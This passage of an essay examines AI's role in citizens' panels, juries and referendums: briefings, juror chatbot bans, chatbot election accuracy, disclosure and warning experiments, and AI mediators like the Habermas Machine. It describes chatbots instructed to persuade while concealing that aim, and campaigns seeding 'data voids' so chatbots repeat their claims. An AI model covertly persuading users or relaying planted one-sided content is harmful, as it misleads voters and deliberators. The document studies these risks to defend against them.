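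Oregon goes further and asks ordinary voters to write part of the guide. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, a panel of about two dozen voters chosen by lottery spends several days on one ballot measure. The panel questions the two campaigns and independent experts, then writes a one-page statement with its main findings and the best arguments for and against the measure. The state prints the statement in the voters' pamphlet.

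John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues (2018) studied the statement on a 2010 measure to lengthen some criminal sentences, which the panel opposed by 21 to 3. In an online experiment, reading the statement changed what voters knew about the measure and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey of actual voters gave more mixed results. The measure passed with about 57 percent of the vote, and a medical marijuana measure that the panel had narrowly supported failed. Later experiments by Kristinn Már and Gastil found that the statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, even when the facts were awkward for their own party. The review therefore seems to improve knowledge more reliably than it changes results, as a briefing should. But it reaches only people who read the pamphlet, and it depends on donations because the state does not fund it.

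| Method | Who prepares the material | Main protection | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Polling | Organisers, with an advisory committee | Opposing sides review the draft | The options are fixed in advance |
| Panel on OECD principles | A team at arm's length from the authority | Members can call their own witnesses | Arm's length is hard to achieve when the authority pays |
| Irish referendum | An independent commission | A ban on public money for one side | No official statement of the arguments |
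| California guide | An official analyst and both campaigns | Rebuttals, and a period for legal challenges | Long, and many voters skip it |
| Oregon review | A lottery-chosen panel | Voters question both campaigns | Little money, and one measure at a time |

The most useful lesson from Oregon for a sortition panel is that ordinary people can write a briefing themselves. A city could have ten residents, chosen separately from the deciding panel, spend a weekend questioning both sides and writing its first page.

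### What parties and rules of evidence do in a trial

Juries rely on opposing lawyers, under a judge's control, to check what they are told, rather than on a neutral briefing. This works because each lawyer has access to the underlying material and a strong motive to find the other's mistakes.

Two of the federal rules address faults that AI summaries have. If a lawyer introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the opponent require any other part that the jury should, in fairness, consider at the same time. Rule 1006 allows a party to summarise records too bulky for court, but only if the other parties can examine the originals. A panel could adopt both with little change. The first would have required the summary to give the 9-in-100 figure as well as the 3-in-100 one, and the second would have let claimants' advocates examine the audit.

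The rules are less settled when the evidence comes from AI. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that it is reliable, but there is a gap in the rules for other witnesses. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, relays law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin's solution draws on the hearsay rule, which limits the use of statements made outside court.

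Federal judges had proposed a different one, Rule 707. It would have applied when a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same conclusion from a human would have been expert testimony. Law360 gives the example of software that analyses whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. The judge could have admitted the output only if it passed the tests for human experts, which require sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Basic scientific instruments would have been exempt.

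The proposal drew criticism during the public comment period, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, presumably because it seemed to let parties present AI conclusions without an expert whom the other side could cross-examine.

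The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. In June, according to the law firm Proskauer, the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study, together with separate work on deepfakes. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn, but Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as edging towards shelving the project. American states have not agreed on an approach either. Ontario has moved faster, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text of its draft civil rules was due in November.

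So at the end of 2026, American jurors depend mostly on the older protections: a judge's general power to exclude unfair or unreliable evidence, and an opposing lawyer who notices the problem. These protections are still considerable, but a wealthy defendant can hire someone to find the flaws in an AI analysis, while a public defender with eighty open cases may not have the time.

### Four ways to use AI in a briefing

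The simplest arrangement is to ban the use of AI in preparing the material. Members then know that a named person wrote each page, and they can question that person. But material written by people can also have serious omissions, as the Swiss booklet did, and a ban is hard to enforce when witnesses use AI to draft their own submissions. The drawbacks of a ban are greatest when the evidence is long and technical. A ban makes sense for a short briefing on a question that is mainly about values, or when the organisers have nobody competent to check a model's work.

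Having human editors revise AI drafts is cheaper and will probably become the default. The quality of the material then depends largely on the editors, who need access to the sources, enough time and no stake in the answer. Jakesch's experiment is a reason for them to write down the essential facts before they see a draft. If the welfare department employs them, human oversight adds little beyond formal approval.

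A third possibility is to let each side write its own case, as in a trial, using its own AI. Each side can then point out what the other omits, so the organisers don't have to notice everything themselves. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) provides some experimental support. Two models argued for rival answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, against 60 percent without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. A briefing similarly needs shared documents that members can trust both sides to have quoted accurately.

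Rival AIs also have weaknesses. The questions in that experiment had right answers, but a panel also has to decide which harms matter more. A better model or a bigger budget could give one side an unfair advantage. Giving both sides the same model would make their skill more equal, but it would also make them more likely to miss the same thing. Both advocates may also have reasons to hide a compromise.

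The fourth arrangement lets the deliberators choose the AI. This makes the choice independent of the proposer, and members may trust the result more. But they would probably not choose well, because most people would pick the model they already use or the one that writes most pleasantly, and neither is a sign of accuracy. Organisers could improve the choice by showing members how several models summarised an old report with known traps in it. Even then, members would have to meet and choose before anyone could write the briefing, so this arrangement suits follow-up research better than the first document.

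For a contested proposal with a technical audit, rival AIs are the best of the four options, provided that an independent human editor controls a short page of common facts. This is mainly because the arrangement does not require the organisers to be both neutral and thorough. If there is no organised opponent, somebody has to pay for one, or the city should instead use AI drafts under independent editors.

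### A briefing for the benefits panel

In the invented city, the ordinance gives the job to the city auditor, who does not report to the welfare department. The department argues for the system, and a legal-aid charity that represents claimants argues against it, with a grant equal to what the department spends on its case. Both may use any AI, and both get the full audit and the data behind it. The auditor's two editors may also use AI, but not the model the benefits system runs on.

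Before anyone drafts the material, the editors read the audit and list the facts that must appear. They assume that a tenth of the city's 10,000 claims a year come from people with irregular earnings. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 6 in 100 of those claims, and the system wrongly refuses 9 in 100.

| | Claims a year | Wrongly refused by caseworkers | Wrongly refused by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 1,000 | 60 | 90 |
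| Everyone else | 9,000 | 640 | 210 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **700** | **300** |

The department's AI writes that the system would save 400 people a year from being wrongly refused. The charity's AI writes that wrongful refusals would rise by half among the people least able to wait for an appeal. Both statements are correct, and a member who read only one would have a poor idea of the choice.

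The department then uses its model to find a real weakness in the charity's case. The auditors tested the system on 1,000 old claims, but only 100 of them involved irregular earnings, and the system got 9 of those wrong. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 16 in 100. The caseworkers' figure of 6, which comes from a much larger sample, falls inside that range, so the system might be no worse than they are for this group, or it might make more than twice as many errors. The "90" in the table is therefore too precise, and the editors replace it with "90, but perhaps 50 to 160".

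They also ask the auditors to test 400 more claims from people with irregular earnings. If the rate stays at 9 in 100, the plausible range narrows to about 7 to 12, and members can be fairly confident that the system is worse for this group. The extra testing takes a few weeks of an auditor's time. Its results would be the most valuable information in the briefing, and better drafting could not replace them.

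Neither the department nor the charity mentions the option of letting the system approve claims while caseworkers decide every refusal. The department would save less money that way, and the charity hopes to defeat the plan outright. The editors find the option in a list of alternatives that their own model produced at the framing stage, ask the department to estimate its cost, and put it on the first page. If the system proposes to refuse 2,000 claims a year, caseworkers would decide 2,000 cases instead of 10,000, which is slower than full automation but far cheaper than the present arrangement.

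The finished briefing has two pages of common facts, three pages from each side and a one-page reply from each. It gives the date and source of every number, and a range where there is one. The editors test whether outsiders understand the briefing. Three weeks before the panel first meets, they publish it with the audit and a record of which models each side used. Anyone can then object within ten days, and the editors answer each objection in writing.

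The ordinance also requires anyone who later learns of a mistake in the common facts to report it within two days. If the mistake could plausibly change a member's vote, the auditor postpones the decision until all 60 members have had the correction for a week. Swiss officials had a better estimate before the 2016 vote, but no rule required them to publish it.

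## Handling the AI that deliberators consult on their own

The briefing rules cover only what the organisers hand out. After the first session, a member of the benefits panel can ask a chatbot on her phone whether systems like this one treat people fairly. Neither the department nor the charity will see the answer or be able to reply to it. Jurors and voters can also consult chatbots. Courts forbid jurors from doing so, but no democratic government could realistically forbid voters from doing it. Panel organisers have to make their own rule.

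### The ban on research by jurors

Jurors may use only what they hear in court. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal judges in the western United States, tells jurors not to search the internet, consult a dictionary or look up the law until the trial is over. It explains that nobody has tested what a juror finds alone the way a trial tests sworn testimony.

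Chatbots make the problem worse because their answers sound authoritative. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) gives the example of a juror who asks for the legal standard for negligence. The chatbot answers in confident legal prose with citations, but it may follow another state's law or cite a case that doesn't exist. If so, the juror deliberates using a false instruction that the lawyers can't object to because they don't know about it.

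Since 2015, the Juries Act 1974 has made it a crime in England and Wales for a juror, during the trial, to deliberately seek information that they know, or ought to know, may be relevant to the case. The Act lists asking a question and searching an electronic database as ways of seeking information, so it covers chatbots without naming them. Passing the results to other jurors is a separate offence. Each offence carries up to two years in prison.

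Judges have sent jurors to prison for doing their own research. One received four months in October 2025, according to the Press Association's *Jail for Cardiff juror who did his own research into murder trial* (2025). He had read a newspaper article about joint enterprise, the doctrine under which several people can be guilty of one murder, and an usher overheard him telling other jurors about it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Former Cheshire Police officer jailed for researching a defendant* describes a six-month sentence in a case where fellow jurors alerted the judge. Hulse (2026), in *Swindon man sentenced after admitting carrying out research*, reports that a juror asked the others whether they had looked up the same man he had, and the foreperson then told the court clerk.

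All three were discovered because they talked. None had used AI, but a juror who put the same questions to a chatbot at home and kept quiet would probably never be discovered. The ban therefore works best against research that reaches the rest of the jury, which is also the most harmful kind, and does little about a lone juror who votes based on a private answer.

Enforcing the ban can mean restarting the trial. In 2014, a juror in a Liverpool drugs trial looked up a defendant on his phone, which wasted £80,000, the Law Gazette reported. *Pensioner arrested after Sheffield Crown Court trial halted* (Higgens, 2026) describes a trial over serious sexual allegations that the judge abandoned in its fifth week because of an alleged jury irregularity. Witnesses may then have to give their evidence again.

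The clearest documented case involving a chatbot comes from a murder trial in Georgia. During jury selection in June 2026, a court clerk told the judge that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others who were waiting. The judge held that person in contempt, released the rest of the jury pool and moved the trial to November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

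### Overturning a verdict in the United States

If the research comes to light only after the verdict, an American court must first decide whether there was misconduct and then whether it influenced the result. Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow in some form, complicates the second step because it lets jurors testify that outside information reached them but not how it affected their votes. Judges therefore usually ask whether the information would probably have swayed a typical juror.

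If a juror consulted a newspaper article, the court can read it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, so the court needs the juror's own record of the conversation, which the juror may have deleted. As of June 2026, National Law Review reported no known civil verdict that a court had overturned because a juror used AI, but said that cases had likely gone undetected.

A judge who hears an allegation during the trial has a better chance of dealing with it, but has to ask specific questions. In *State v. Byrd* (2025), New Jersey's highest court considered a murder trial in which a juror had allegedly done outside research and texted a defendant. Appellate Law NJ's *Murder Trial Judge Inadequately Addressed Juror Misconduct* (2025) explains that the trial judge questioned the juror too vaguely to find out what had happened, so the high court sent the case back for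 a proper inquiry.

Thorough inquiries could also weaken a juror's power to refuse a verdict, which the unanimity rule exists to protect. A Massachusetts murder trial ended without a verdict in September 2026 because one juror held out for conviction against eleven. The defence then asked the judge to question him about alleged phone use during deliberations, which the state prohibits, and to obtain records of his calls and texts. Casey (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*, notes that the juror has not been accused of wrongdoing, and the reported allegations do not involve AI. If such requests became routine, holdouts would have to expect the losing side to search their phones.

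### What judges tell jurors about chatbots

Many jury instructions still cover chatbots only by implication. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020), written for federal courts, predate ChatGPT by more than two years. The Ninth Circuit's instruction, revised in March 2025, names Facebook, TikTok and five other platforms but no chatbots, although its ban on "any research" clearly includes them.

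A juror who asks an assistant to explain a word the judge used may not think of it as research, and someone who types a name into a search engine may get an AI summary without asking for one. National Law Review advises lawyers to request an instruction that names generative AI and to ask prospective jurors whether they use it. A good instruction would also mention those two situations and tell jurors to send the judge a note instead. Jurors have more reason to obey if the judge's answer is useful. A juror who asks what "reasonable doubt" means and hears the same sentence read out again may well look it up on a phone.

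### How voters use chatbots

Unlike jurors, referendum voters are free to do their own research, so the practical questions are how many of them ask chatbots and what answers they get.

In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 people, 15 percent of registered voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to say so. Far more people encounter AI without seeking it out. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, cites surveys in which about 10 percent of Americans get news from chatbots and 60 percent read AI summaries of search results (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

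The same report has the most detailed data on accuracy. In June 2026 the researchers asked the free versions of six models about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official sources. In English, 29 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12 percent were bad enough to seriously mislead a voter. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, against 61 percent for Meta's. The researchers chose states whose rules had changed or caused disputes, so the average American probably got better answers.

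Across all the models, 55 percent of answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent in English. A bad answer can make a voter miss a deadline and lose their vote without changing anyone's opinion, and such errors will affect some groups more than others.

The models did better with false rumours. When a question assumed something untrue, such as fraud that had not happened, no model endorsed the claim more than 4 percent of the time.

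Other reviews found higher error rates. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), published the day before the November elections, reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, which got basic facts wrong up to 48 percent of the time. The studies used different questions and definitions of error, so the figures do not show that chatbots got worse between May and November.

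Few of these tests covered the content of ballot measures, which matters most for a referendum. In one example from Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), a reporter asked ChatGPT in October 2026 about Proposition 4, a campaign-finance measure on California's ballot, and it described an old bond measure with the same number.

Chatbots also sometimes recommend a side. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two places in the mayoral primary and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another Democratic candidate, Nithya Raman. A politically minded friend might have told her the same thing, but a friend advises only a handful of people, while a popular model might give similar advice to every voter with similar aims. This single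 conversation doesn't show how often chatbots give such advice.

AI companies have concentrated on voting logistics. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promised to show Americans registration and polling place information from Democracy Works, a non-profit, and vote counts from the Associated Press. That should reduce errors about where and when to vote, but it doesn't help a voter who wants to know what an amendment would do.

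### How campaigns shape the answers

Chatbots that search the web depend on what they find there, so campaigns have started writing for them. Marketplace describes CampSight, a tool from the liberal-leaning group Run for Something that shows candidates how chatbots describe them. CampSight found that chatbots gave confused answers to questions about a seat on a Denver-area transit board. In such cases, some chatbots answered that the office wasn't real. A candidate for the seat fixed this by getting himself and his opponents profiled on Ballotpedia, an online election encyclopedia. A consultant told Marketplace that candidates also need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that AI companies use for training.

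The Denver candidate left voters, including opponents, better informed. The same technique can serve one side. De la Fuente and colleagues point to earlier work by their institute on "data voids", topics with so little reliable information that whoever publishes about them can influence what chatbots tell people. This works poorly for a presidential race, which thousands of sources already cover, but well for an obscure constitutional amendment and even better for a city's benefits system. If the vendor has written nearly everything online about its software, chatbots will probably repeat the vendor's account to any panel member who asks.

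Errors that campaigners plant won't cancel out across the electorate, as random errors might. Organisers can make planting harder by publishing the full briefing, with its sources, on an ordinary web page that search tools can read. They should do this before the campaigns fill the gap with their own material.

In November 2026, there was little sign that AI had changed any election result. In *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, the French sociologist Romain Badouard (2026) recalls an older reason to doubt its influence. Since the 1950s, media research has found that people are influenced mostly by those around them, and only indirectly by newspapers or broadcasts. He adds that chatbots might be different because they hold personal conversations over long periods. Badouard wonders how many French voters will ask a chatbot on 18 April 2027, the day of the presidential first round, whom to vote for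 in light of months of earlier conversations.

### Testing a label against the chatbot's instructions

Some chatbots work openly for a campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that text voters, answer from material the campaign has approved and sometimes try to change people's minds. Organisers could require such a chatbot to identify itself as AI or to show its operator's instructions.

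*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a late July 2026 experiment that compared these two requirements. The researchers recruited 1,500 British adults and assigned each person one of 60 policy issues on which AI had proved persuasive in earlier research. Participants rated the policy before and after two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

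A third of participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
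| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no measurable difference, and the result was precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Although 98 percent of people remembered the label afterwards, they learned nothing from it, because at least 98 percent of every group, including the one without a label, already knew they were talking to AI.

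Quoting the instructions reduced the persuasion by about half, whether or not people had initially liked the policy. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for it.

The card combined three pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The order to conceal the goal may account for much of the effect, since it looks like an admission of bad faith. A campaign could leave that order out of its instructions, which would make the card milder. It could also lie about the instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The effect may also weaken once people have seen many of these cards.

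### Testing a general warning

Showing people an AI's instructions works only if somebody can obtain them. No campaign runs a panel member's own assistant, and its developer may not publish all of its instructions. Organizers can warn members about AI in general without anyone's cooperation.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning about language models on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that the models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which way the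 model would argue.

Without a warning, people's answers moved an average of 8.4 points towards the model's side, though this varied widely by topic. Warnings reduced this movement by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60). The general warning alone reduced it by 46 percent. Also telling people the model's side had no measurable further effect, but the second study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

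These figures may somewhat understate how well a warning protects people. The model nearly always argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore reflect this tendency rather than persuasion, and a warning could not have prevented that part.

The two experiments are consistent with each other. People become more careful when they learn that the machine may be giving them one side of the story, but telling them that they are talking to a machine has no effect, because they already know it. Research on rumours also gives some support for written warnings. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-written material that explained false election claims in advance, and static articles reduced belief in the claims about as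 much as chatbot conversations did.

A warning can also make people discount accurate information. Every chatbot in the two persuasion experiments was instructed to persuade, so neither study shows how warned people respond to an accurate and balanced answer. The warning did not significantly lower trust in AI overall, which is encouraging. But a warned panel member who asks how often caseworkers make mistakes, and gets the correct figure, might give it too little weight.

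### What Article 50 requires

The European Union has made the weaker of the two disclosures compulsory. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, days after the British experiment ended. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

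Article 50 does not require a chatbot's operator to disclose who is behind the chatbot or what it has been instructed to argue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the recipient. That regulation does not currently cover chatbots. A government that relies on Article 50 alone during a referendum should not expect the required notice to make voters harder to persuade.

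### Comparing the options

Organisers can ban outside AI, supply a common tool, require disclosure, warn people or isolate them.

| Option | Main cost | Who loses by it | Can organisers enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Abandoned trials, and no quick way to check a claim | People who use AI to translate or to read difficult text | Mostly against those who talk about what they found |
| Common tool | Building and testing it, and errors that reach everyone | People who dislike chatbots or speak a language it handles badly | They control the tool but can't stop people using others |
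| Disclosure of instructions | Audits | Campaigns that disclose honestly while rivals do not | Only with legal powers, and only against operators they can identify |
| Warning | Almost nothing | Whichever side accurate AI answers would have helped | They can show it to everyone but can't make anyone heed it |
| Isolation | Hotels, lost wages and childcare | Carers and people who can't leave work | Yes, for a few days |

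Isolating members is the only reliable way to keep them away from their phones, but it changes who can serve. A panel that shut its members in a hotel for six weeks would lose most single parents and small shopkeepers, and the lottery would no longer produce a cross-section of the city. Collecting phones at the door during sessions is easy and keeps chatbots out of the discussion, but members can still use them in the evenings.

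Common tools have had promising trials with voters. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) tested one on 2,474 people in California and Texas, who rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. Macdonald (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot that explained party positions produced large gains in knowledge among nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35. But trust doesn't establish that a tool is accurate, and a tool's errors do more damage when people trust it.

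For juries, the ban on outside research is still the right rule, because opposing lawyers have to be able to answer everything the jury relies on. Judges should explicitly include chatbots in the ban and make it easy for jurors to ask the court questions. For referendums, the realistic measures are a general warning in the official leaflet, early publication of reliable material, and a legal duty on campaigns to disclose the instructions they give their chatbots.

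A panel should probably not ban its members from consulting AI on their own. They have weeks at home, nobody can check what they do there, and those who obeyed would know less than those who didn't. A ban would also encourage members to hide what a chatbot had told them. In the invented city, a one-sided chatbot that every member used could move five to nine of the 60 votes. If a warning halved that effect, the chatbot could still move two to five votes, and losing five would overturn an approval that had 44.

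The auditor's editors therefore read out a general warning at the start of every session and ask members to bring any AI answer that has affected their thinking. The department and the charity each reply to these answers in front of everyone. Before each session, the editors also put 20 likely questions to six popular chatbots and spend a day or two checking the 120 answers against the audit. In the second week, four of the six repeat the vendor's claim that its system "outperforms caseworkers for all groups". The editors trace the claim to a page on the vendor's website and, at the next session, show members that page next to the audit's figures for people with irregular earnings.

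## Running the discussion when AI moderates or summarises

Once the editors have corrected the vendor's claim, the 60 members of the benefits panel start their discussions at ten tables of six. The organisers can supply AI tools of their own for this stage. A one-to-one coach asks members about their views before they meet. During the discussion, an automated moderator queues speakers, limits their time and prompts people who have stayed quiet. Transcription software records each table, and a language model sorts the remarks into themes. Other systems draft a statement for the whole group to approve.

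Mistakes in a transcript are usually easy to fix because the speaker can correct them. Mistakes in moderating are harder to notice because nobody knows what a member would have said if given another minute to speak. Drafting the group's statement matters most for a consent checkpoint, because whoever writes it strongly influences what the group has agreed to.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known drafting system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Participants do not talk to one another. The system acts like a mediator who sees each side privately and then proposes a text. One question takes about 15 minutes:

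1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model turns these opinions into many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on the opinion that person wrote.
4. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Its counting method keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
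5. Participants rank the leading candidates themselves, and each of them writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. Participants rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as the mediator, with training and a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better.

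Groups also ended up less divided. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. However, opinions converged about as much in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so the procedure may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

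The criticism round helped dissenters. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29 percent of members. The researchers analysed the wording and found that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one.

Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the system in three weekly online sessions, without expert witnesses. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, enough to change the result of a simple-majority vote. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But no parallel group discussed the same questions without the system, so ordinary discussion might have moved people as far.

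### Criticisms and the 2026 reassessment

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. They suspect that participants trusted the system because they believed it was objective and misunderstood the choices behind it, such as how it counts rankings, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. If so, the high ratings are weaker evidence that the statements were fair.

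Others object to the aim of finding agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, criticise the wider habit of treating democratic problems as technical ones. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, doubt that a process in which participants never meet counts as deliberation. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but calls for AI to strengthen the human side of the process.

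Tessler and colleagues partly answered the point about consensus by noting that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of where they still disagree. This defence is reasonable when the statement only informs a later decision. But a panel with a veto also needs to know how many members would approve each plan, and a text that everyone can accept may hide that.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the designers' own reassessment, is more cautious about fairness. It reports that the simulated election did most to produce statements that groups endorsed, so the main concern is whether the system predicts members' rankings accurately. Language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves poorly. The group's statement would then reflect those people's views less well, even though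 the system weights every vote equally. Designers can change the counting rule to favour minorities, but that doesn't correct a wrong prediction. The paper calls for tools that keep checking whether the system follows its stated principles. The original system also can't check facts, so if members misunderstand the audit, the statement may repeat their mistake.

### Trials of moderators and coaches

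Automated moderation has been used longest in Deliberative Polls on Stanford's online platform, which gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time and prompts those who have not spoken. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and others as evidence that men and women take part more equally in AI-facilitated discussions than in traditional meetings. The traditional meetings were held in person, so the online format may explain some of the difference.

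Giving everyone equal speaking time has drawbacks. Chwalisz and colleagues note that some people need longer to make a point, and that two members may need a quick exchange to clear something up. A facilitator told them that rigid limits could make some participants anxious enough to withdraw. They also ask what software would do when someone bursts into tears, which happens fairly often in such meetings.

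A live AI facilitator may make little difference. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money among charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without the facilitator, and ratings of feeling heard were 4.4 with it and 4.5 without.

Having AI speak for a weaker member of a group can backfire. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, AI reworded the junior's messages and passed them on. Participation rose, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine. When AI instead posted its own counterarguments to the majority view, the atmosphere improved. Neither method changed who won, as about 80 percent of decisions followed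 the seniors' preference in every condition. A claimant on the benefits panel who is nervous about speaking would probably do better if a human facilitator invited her to speak than if software spoke for her.

The most encouraging trial tested a chatbot that coached people before a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in 391 groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked them to separate what they knew from what they assumed and to imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The coached groups' discussions scored higher on a standard index covering justification, respect and efforts to find agreement. About 62 percent of these groups scored above the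 median control group, while the written exercise had no detectable benefit. The gain was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

One weakness is that the same language model served as both coach and grader, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues did compare its scores with another model's and with human judgements of 108 messages.

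Coaching changed opinions earlier, but not more overall. About 30 percent of coached participants changed their answer before the discussion began, compared with 17 percent of the control group. This coach had instructions to be neutral, but if the welfare department supplied a slanted one, much of the persuasion could happen in private, before anyone at the table could object. The city auditor should therefore choose the coach and publish its instructions.

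There is less evidence from real panels. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. This is probably the strongest case for AI in a panel, since some members could hardly have taken part otherwise. But Chwalisz and colleagues report no measurements, and one of them runs the company that makes the tool. In Japan, assembly members have used a reflection tool after hearing an expert, then shared the results on a screen at each table. One of the tool's developers warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which software makes a person's views more coherent and presents the result as the person's own.

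AI may also affect who agrees to serve. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This would only shrink the pool of volunteers for most topics, but for the benefits panel it would remove many of the people most likely to vote no. The invitation should therefore promise that members can take part without using AI.

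### Cheaper deliberation or weaker skills

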